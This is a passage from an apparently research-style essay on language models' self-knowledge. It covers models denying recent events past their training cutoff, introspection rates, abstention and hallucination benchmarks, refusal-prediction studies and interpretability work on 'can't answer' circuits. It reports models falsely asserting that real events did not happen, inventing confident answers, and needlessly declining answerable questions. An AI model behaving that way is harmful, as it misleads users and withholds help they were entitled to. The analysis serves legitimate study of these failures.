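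Some models deny such events anyway. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes more of the answer, in which ChatGPT attributed the question to a "mix-up", blamed sensational headlines, and insisted that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not, according to *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

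Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour, given the models' cutoffs. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no record of the capture, but not why it denied that the capture had happened. The answer "I have no information about this" would have been true and equally consistent with the cutoff.

The problem extends beyond one event. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed models news passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models answered yes for 92–100% of the invented articles, but also for 46% of the genuine recent ones overall (range 20–68%).

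Accuracy in fact-checking is a poor guide to whether such denials are justified. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from after its cutoff. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it rose from 73% before the cutoff to 80% after it. The mix of claims may explain the difference, since a model that rejects everything it has not heard of scores higher when more of the claims are false. A more informative measure would be how often models mention that they may be out of date. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, only Yi-large did so consistently.

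Models suspend judgement much more often when a question does not ask them to accept or reject a report. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know. It estimated each model's real cutoff from sudden drops in the quality of the model's answers. The table compares the last such drop with the cutoff the model gave and the one its developer published.

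| Model | Cutoff the model gave | Developer's cutoff | Last measured drop | Declined to answer after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
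| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

Most of these questions assume that the event happened, as in "Who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel?", so a model that does not decline to answer will usually invent an answer. But Pęzik and colleagues also mention the question of when the boxer George Foreman died. He died in March 2025, but a model might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. They call this reply reasonable given the training data, but like the older-brother argument, it depends on the premise that the model would have heard of his death, and here that premise is false.

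The table also shows that models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff, and that this error has little to do with whether they decline. Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff eight months too early and still declined almost every question about events after its actual cutoff. gpt-oss-120b put its cutoff at September 2021, two years too early. If it had acted on that date, it would have declined nearly every question about later events, but it declined only 6% of questions about events before September 2023.

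A single cutoff date is a crude summary of what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions about events up to February 2023, 47% from then until December 2024, and 95% after that. This is roughly how a model should behave if its chance of having learned about an event falls in stages.

A model's knowledge can also end earlier for some subjects than for others. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation rates. Models chose a value and marked whether they knew it or were guessing. On facts dated after each model's accuracy dropped, GPT-5 marked 100% of its answers as guesses, GPT-4o 97%, DeepSeek-V3.2 96% and Llama-3.3-70B 78%. Llama's accuracy fell to chance on economic facts dated after mid-2021, but it still marked many of those dated up to early 2023 as known.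 Its last drop in the news test did not come until September 2023. A model that relied on its general cutoff would therefore overestimate what it knew about the economy.

GPT-5 was also too cautious about earlier facts, marking 46% of its answers as guesses although it could answer three-quarters of those questions correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model denies knowing about anything after its stated cutoff, although its real knowledge may extend a few months past that date.

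A model also has to account for the time since its cutoff. If it treats the end of its training data as the present, there is no later period it could have missed, and "I would know" looks true. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions give a current year within one year of the end of their training data. Stating a different year in the instructions changed the year they gave in 95% of cases, but it hardly affected their verb tenses. When they continued a phrase such as "In 2024 there", the point at which they switched from "was" to "is" or "will" moved to the new year in under 2% of cases. Telling a model the date therefore doesn't change everything that depends on it, and the paper did not test whether it makes a model less likely to deny recent events.

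## How closely trained models' reports match what they know

A language model can report that it does not know the answer to a question and then answer it correctly, or claim to know the answer and get it wrong. An agent that satisfies KD45 cannot make the corresponding mistakes about its own beliefs. Measuring how often language models make these mistakes therefore requires a notation that represents what a model knows separately from what it reports knowing.

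### Why KD45 rules out the mistake

An agent could be wrong about whether it believes p in two ways, and KD45 makes both contradictory:

- **It believes p but believes that it does not (Kp and K¬Kp).** By axiom 4, Kp implies KKp. The agent then believes both Kp and ¬Kp, which axiom D forbids.
- **It does not believe p but believes that it does (¬Kp and KKp).** By axiom 5, ¬Kp implies K¬Kp. The agent again believes both Kp and ¬Kp, which axiom D forbids.

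So in KD45, KKp is equivalent to Kp, and K¬Kp is equivalent to ¬Kp. Dropping axiom 4 would allow the first mistake, and dropping axiom 5 would allow the second. But K would still stand only for what the agent believes, while someone testing a model can observe both its answers and its reports about itself.

### Separating knowledge from reports

In the rest of this section, Kp means that the model consistently answers question p correctly, even when the question is repeated or reworded. Rp means that the model reports knowing the answer, either by saying so or by answering when it could have declined. Both definitions describe the model's behaviour and assume nothing about its internal workings.

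This K requires a correct answer, so it is closer to knowledge than to belief. A model that confidently gives a false answer counts as not knowing, like Clara, who was sure her stolen car was still outside.

The two introspection axioms become Kp → Rp and ¬Kp → ¬Rp. A real model satisfies each of them only some of the time, so one can state them as rates:

- **Positive introspection rate:** the share of known questions that the model reports knowing.
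- **Negative introspection rate:** the share of unknown questions that it does not report knowing.

Suppose one asks a model 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Reported known | Not reported known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Unknown | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The positive rate is 550 out of 600, or 92%, and the negative rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always reported knowing the answer would have a positive rate of 100% and a negative rate of 0%, and a model that always reported not knowing would have the reverse.

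Error counts can also mislead. The model in the table wrongly claims to know 200 answers and wrongly disclaims 50. If it had the same two error rates but knew the answers to 900 of the questions, it would wrongly claim 50 and wrongly disclaim 75. Most of its errors would then be failures of positive introspection, but only because there would be fewer answers it could wrongly claim to know.

### Calibration is not enough

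Many studies instead measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, its confidence matches its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so nobody could use it to decide which answers to trust.

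The reverse is also possible. If the model states 90% confidence for every answer it knows and 80% for every answer it does not know, its calibration error is 0.38, which is very poor. Yet a threshold of 85% separates the known answers from the unknown ones perfectly.

### Questions a model should decline

Research on language models' self-knowledge predates current systems by several generations. According to Gondil's *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could often, but not always, identify which facts they knew. Yin and colleagues had mixed results in 2023 when they examined whether models know what they do not know.

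AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) measures abstention across 20 datasets. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reports that on this benchmark, fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects the training covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, each pair consisting of a reasoning and a non-reasoning version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

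Giving models more time to reason also made them worse at abstaining, because they used the time to invent information that the question had left out. One would expect the opposite if real reasoners approach Moore's ideal as their resources grow, as they are supposed to. Reasoning can't supply missing information that a question needs, and a good reasoner would notice this and stop.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

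Most tests give a model no reason to decline to answer. As Ravikumar points out, a random guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a mark on average, while declining scores nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses a different scoring rule. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

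The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Ravikumar notes that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. If answering counts as claiming to know, this is roughly the share of unknown questions that the model claims to know, or 100% minus its negative introspection rate.

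Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy so far, answering 67.2% of questions correctly. But of the rest, it answered 72.6% wrongly instead of giving a partly right answer or refusing. Out of 1,000 questions, that makes about 672 right answers, 238 wrong ones, 24 partly right ones and 66 refusals. Its negative introspection rate was therefore well below the 50% in the invented example.

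In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* can be used to compare Fable 5.1 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
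| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but Carbon was much better at not answering when it would have been wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%.

The benchmark counts every declined question as one the model did not know, so these results don't establish how good Carbon's positive introspection is. In the worst case, where a model knew the answer to every question it did not fully answer, the positive rate would be only about 61% for Carbon and about 87% for Fable 5.1. Finding the true rates would require making the models answer the questions they declined.

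A low hallucination rate is therefore not always a sign of self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, but it was not among the leaders in accuracy.

Newer models don't always have lower rates either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Google's rate in late 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates before and after a new release. The figures for Anthropic's Opus models come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

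| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92% | GPT-6 Astra: 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 36% | Claude Opus 5: 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 64% | Claude Fable 5.1: 73% |

The Google models took different versions of the test, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain a drop of 77 points. GPT-6 Astra also gained 4 points in accuracy, so it did not lower its rate just by declining more questions indiscriminately. Fable 5.1 gained 1.8 points in accuracy over Fable 5, but the share of questions it got wrong rose by about the same amount, so its net score did not change. That is what one would expect if its extra answers were right about half the time.

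Increasing reasoning effort near the top of its range makes little difference on this test. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. Most of the questions are factual, and a model that never learned a fact usually cannot work it out by reasoning longer.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the benchmark asks each of its 3,000 questions once. This limits its use for measuring K, because a single right answer does not show that the model would give it consistently.

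The company also runs Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and a revised version called HLE-Diamond, which it scores only on whether the answers are right. Fable 5.1 got 59.1% on the original exam, but an accuracy score doesn't measure whether a model can identify which of its answers are right.

### Which kind of introspection fails more often

Estimating both rates requires knowing what a model would have answered if it had not been allowed to decline. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested eleven models with and without the option to decline, using the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

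In one condition, the models reasoned and then had to choose an answer. In another, they listed the information they would need, gave each item a confidence between 0 and 1, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. The table shows the average results as numbers of questions.

| | Had to answer | Could decline |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 710 | 642 |
| Wrong | 107 | 73 |
| Declined | 0 | 101 |

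When the models could decline, they gave about 34 fewer wrong answers and about 68 fewer right ones. They would have answered about two-thirds of the declined questions correctly. This fits Şenol's own breakdown, which classes 69% of these abstentions as "lost value". The models still did better than chance, since 87% of their forced answers were right and declining at random would have lost a right answer that often.

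If the procedure changed only which questions the models answered, their positive introspection rate was about 90% (they answered 642 of the 710 questions they knew) and their negative rate was about 32% (they declined 34 of the 107 they didn't know). The numbers of errors were similar, with 68 questions wrongly declined and 73 answered wrong, but the error rate was much higher on the questions they didn't know because there were far fewer of them.

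TruthfulQA probably makes models' negative introspection look worse than it is on ordinary questions. Like Clara, a model that has absorbed a popular misconception treats its answer as knowledge, so it may have no sign of its ignorance to detect.

The balance between the two errors also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the share of questions the models answered from 87.6% to 94.5%, and the share of all questions they got wrong from 8.9% to 10.9%. Asking the models to reason first did not improve accuracy. When forced to answer, they were right 86.9% of the time with reasoning and 87.2% without.

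Most of the evidence therefore suggests that models are worse at negative introspection than at positive introspection, but there are exceptions. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon seldom claim to know what they do not. GPT-5 failed at positive introspection when it was too cautious about factual questions on economics that it could answer, as described in the previous section.

### Predicting refusals

A model can also be wrong about what it will do. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then made the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Each had three wordings, which made 900 tests per model.

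These refusals are not reports of ignorance. A model usually refuses to explain how to build a weapon because its training forbids it, whether or not it knows how. But the study separates two things that accuracy alone mixes together, namely how well a model distinguishes the cases and which way it leans when unsure. It does so with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

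c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the model claims to know 92% of the questions it knows (the hit rate) and 50% of those it doesn't (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.7. A d′ of 0 would mean the model could not tell known questions from unknown ones, and a negative c means it is biased towards claiming knowledge.

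In Gondil's study, a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a negative c means a lean towards predicting refusal.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 |

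Llama distinguished the requests it would refuse from the others better than GPT-5.2 did, but its predictions were right less often because it predicted refusal too readily. The predictions to which Llama gave the highest confidence rating were right 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall. Sonnet 4.5 gave that rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of these were right.

Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted that it would refuse 60 times and wrongly predicted that it would comply 3 times. GPT-5.2 made the first error 45 times and the second 55 times. These two errors cannot be read as failures of negative and positive introspection, because the labels would switch if the models were asked whether they would comply instead of whether they would refuse.

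All four models did much worse on requests that they refused in some wordings but not in others. Gondil takes this to mean that models know themselves less well near the boundary between what they will and won't do, but part of the drop comes from the experiment's design. If a model refuses a request in one of its three wordings, always predicting compliance is right two times out of three. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69% on these requests, about the same as a predictor that ignored the wording. The Claude models scored 75–79%, so they could anticipate to some extent how the wording would affect them.

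The design also explains why almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, a finding Gondil considers informative. With three wordings per request, the rate will nearly always be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

The hardest topics differed between models. GPT-5.2 predicted itself worst on hate speech, at 82.2%, while the two Claude models were almost perfect on it. The Claude models had the most trouble with weapons, where harmful requests overlap with legitimate questions about history or chemistry.

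The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis includes partial refusals, where a model declines one thing and offers another. If only complete refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes. The drop may only mean that GPT-5.2 included partial refusals when it predicted its behaviour.

### Errors that a model rejects when it sees them alone

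All these measures assume that a model either knows something or does not. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that the same model can get the same inference wrong in one setting and right in another.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models 300 problems in propositional logic and asked for proofs that a program could check. Each step had to state a conclusion and cite at most five earlier statements from which it followed. Nine of the strongest models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote many proofs with steps that did not follow. The researchers took one faulty step from each of these proofs and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed.

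All nine models rejected every one of their own faulty steps. They also described situations in which the cited statements were true and the conclusion false, so they were not rejecting steps indiscriminately. They rated the errors as elementary, with an average difficulty below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn this into an Epistemic Stability Index. If x is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its own judgement of a single step, the index is

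1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof contains one. Scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.62 for GPT-5.2. Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret GPT-5.2's score as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its other judgements, but this overlooks the logarithms, which make the index fall quickly when x is small. Solving the formula for x gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for the two lowest scorers. These contradiction rates are still high for errors that the models themselves judge easy to spot.

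If a stable set in Moore's logic contains a contradiction of this kind, it contains every sentence. The models are more like the agent in step logic, which can temporarily hold two conflicting beliefs because it has not yet compared them.

The result also makes K harder to measure. Under the strict definition, which requires consistent answers, a model does not know whether such a step follows, but a tester who asked about the step only in isolation would conclude that it did. If the model then reported that it knew, its report would be a failure of negative introspection under the strict test but a success under the isolated one.

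Arkoudas and Batzoglou see one advantage in the instability. A model that can detect its own errors when shown them separately can correct a proof by checking it step by step, which wouldn't work if it made the same errors consistently.

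## Whether a model consults its own knowledge when it says "I don't know"

In the logics, K¬Kp is true because p is missing from the agent's beliefs. A language model's "I don't know" may have another cause. For example, a model might have learned that people expect it to decline questions about obscure villages. It would then decline many of them correctly without checking whether it had the answers. The rates in the previous section don't distinguish these cases, because they measure only how often the reports were right.

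Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also requires an introspective report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that declines to answer a question meets this requirement if it declines because it lacks the answer and would have answered if it had known.

### Declining by default

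In 2025, interpretability researchers traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, when it declines to answer a question. They mapped which features strengthen or suppress which others, where a feature is a pattern of activity in the network that tends to accompany a recognisable concept.

If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this response. They are active by default whenever the model is answering a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features associated with him activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

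So the model declines unless something stops it. In the notation for logic programs, its behaviour is roughly

```
decline :- asks_about(X), not familiar(X).
```

This works like one of Reiter's default rules. It also resembles Moore's reasoning, because the model draws its conclusion from something it lacks. But Moore's agent reasons from lacking the answer itself, while the model's rule tests only whether the model recognises the name.

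Let p be the answer to a question about someone, and let F mean that the model recognises that person's name. A model that declines to answer when F is false relies on the premise Kp → F, which is nearly always true, because a model that knows which sport someone plays will usually recognise their name. This has the same form as the older-brother argument: if I knew the answer, I would recognise the name; I don't recognise it, so I don't know the answer. A model that answers when F is true relies on the converse, F → Kp, which is often false, because one can recognise a name and know very little about the person.

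| | Model has the answer | Model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | answers correctly | invents an answer |
| Unfamiliar name | declines needlessly (rare) | declines correctly |

When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, which is a case of the top-right kind. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too.

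When they boosted the "known" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But boosting the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The rule therefore describes only part of what the model does.

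### Signals of familiarity

The evidence for the default circuit came from a handful of prompts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already looked for a similar signal across many names in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men".

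These features affect whether the model declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer than usual. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features were already present in the base model, before any training to decline questions, so that training apparently used an existing signal. The signal also affects recall, because boosting the unknown-entity feature makes later parts of the network attend less to the name when retrieving facts about it.

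The researchers also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and boosting the features shifted its answers only slightly. The features therefore influence whether the model declines to answer much more than what it says about its own knowledge.

The main doubt is whether the signal tracks familiarity with a name or stored facts about it. A model usually has more facts about names it has seen more often, so the two would look much the same in this experiment. Separating them requires looking at familiar subjects that the model is wrong about.

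In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,293 factual sentences to complete. In their example, models strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago, which is useful for some questions but can also lead a model to say he was born there.

To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They called an error "associated" if the output changed more than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

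They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis for telling right from wrong (Llama 3 8B) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
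| Activity just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The model's confidence thus does not help to spot associated errors, and training it to decline helped little. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

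Associated errors resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the subject as strongly as right answers do. But the selection measured only the flow of information from the name, and the probes showed the same similarity in the activity at the name itself. The best probe also performed well above chance, so the model's internal activity contains some information about whether an associated answer is right.

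Even a clear internal signal may not determine the model's output. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from its tendency to decline.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

If a model consults its own internal state, it should know things about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would miss. Philosophers call this privileged access.

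In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character, without writing the reply first. They trained a second model on the same information about the first, then tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted properties of its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama's. GPT-4o was correct about its own replies 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's, so the advantage does not come from one model being more capable. More training examples did not close the gap.

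Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from another model, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story, because they could not work out those replies in advance. A model could use the same method to check whether it knows something, by starting to work out an answer and seeing how confident it is. That would come closer to consulting its knowledge than recognising a name does, but it would still miss confident errors, and they did not test it. The models' advantage in predicting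 themselves also disappeared when they predicted whether a hint or challenge would sway their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation of these results. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict its own behavior better than another model can, even without access to its internal state. A fairer test would compare its predictions with those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

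Researchers tested 21 open models without training them further. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better. They did the same with pairs of words that might continue a text. The models did well by both methods, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

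This shows that Binder and colleagues needed a closer comparison, but it is weaker evidence against introspection in general because the questions were about English rather than the model. A model can judge whether a sentence is grammatical from what it has learned about grammar, so it need not use the probability it would give that sentence. Song and colleagues also note that larger or closed models might give a different result.

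In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access to their own correctness, the property that matters most here. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activity or the activity of another model reading the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

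At first the probes performed about equally well. But on about 80% of factual questions, both models were right or both were wrong, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues then looked just at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, the probe that read the model's own activity did better on factual questions, for every model and every set of questions, but still had no advantage on maths problems.

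The factual advantage was small. It averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 across the network's layers, on the same scale as the table above, when the outside observers included a larger model. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from looking up stored facts. But much of the overall success in predicting right answers came from familiarity. Probes that saw only the names and nouns in a factual question still did fairly well.

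The contrast with maths makes sense because whether a model knows a particular fact depends partly on its training data, which another model can only guess at, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem is visible in the problem itself. However, these results concern probes, so they show that a model contains some private information about its own knowledge, but not that it uses this information when it declines to answer.

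### When an accurate report has the right cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a link between a model's reports and the behaviour they describe. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, each with random preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training included only choices, but they later asked the model how much weight it had given each attribute.

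The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. At one point its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After further training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained small add-ons for new characters on top of the early and late versions of the model. This gave 32 pairs in which both members chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Accurate reporters thus seem to use more of the same parts for both tasks, as we would expect if their reports depend on the process they use to choose.

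Every accurate reporter was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the greater overlap might come from the longer training and have little to do with accuracy. A separate experiment makes this less likely. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate, which suggests that it matters where the network stores what it has learned.

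The method separates groups better than individuals. Some accurate reporters had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which give the right report for the wrong reason. An admission of ignorance based on familiarity would be similar, though the study concerned preferences rather than factual knowledge.

### Noticing a planted concept

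Lindsey tested the causal requirement more directly. He recorded a model's internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

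The injection did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". The model also did not seem to be reporting a detection just to mention the word, since the success rate was still 18% when Lindsey invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

A more serious possibility is that the model notices a disturbance and then guesses what it is about. This would still be a kind of self-monitoring, but the model would not be reading the content of its own state. Injecting random activity also led it to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, although the activity had to be much stronger, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. The model also needed prompting. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just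 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Failures were much more common than successes. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Detecting a concept is also closer to positive introspection than to negative. To say "I don't know" for the right reason, a model must recognise that something is absent. The trials without an injection don't test this well, because a model that always said "no" would pass them all. Opus 4.1's "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If it said "no" in all of the 80% of injected trials where it failed, then by Bayes' rule a "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

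### Familiarity or stored knowledge

The evidence suggests that the answer depends on the subject. For questions about people, places and works, models rely heavily on a learned cue of familiarity. They also contain a weaker signal of whether they have the particular fact, but it is unclear how much this affects what they say. For maths, there is no evidence of privileged access, and a model could judge its chances from how hard the problem looks. After suitable training, models can also report some of their own short outputs and learned preferences, and there is a stronger case that these reports are linked to the model's internal state.

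None of these experiments shows a model finding that a particular fact is missing, which is what K¬Kp describes. Relying on familiarity often leads to the same answer, because models tend to know little about names they don't recognise. The difference matters most for well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, 14% of Llama's completions were associated errors, compared with 1% among the least popular third.

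These studies examined the internal activity of mostly small models, many of them two or more years old. Newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which seldom answers when it would be wrong, may have a finer signal. Researchers could test this by asking them about well-known people and checking whether they decline only the questions whose answers they lack. A model that relied only on recognising the name would treat all questions about a person alike.

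## Whether complete self-knowledge is the right standard for a trained model

Current models regularly break both introspection axioms. How serious this is depends on whether one reads the axioms as a norm for every rational thinker, a specification for one component of an AI system, or an idealisation of yes-or-no belief that fits trained models badly because their knowledge comes in degrees.

### A norm of rationality

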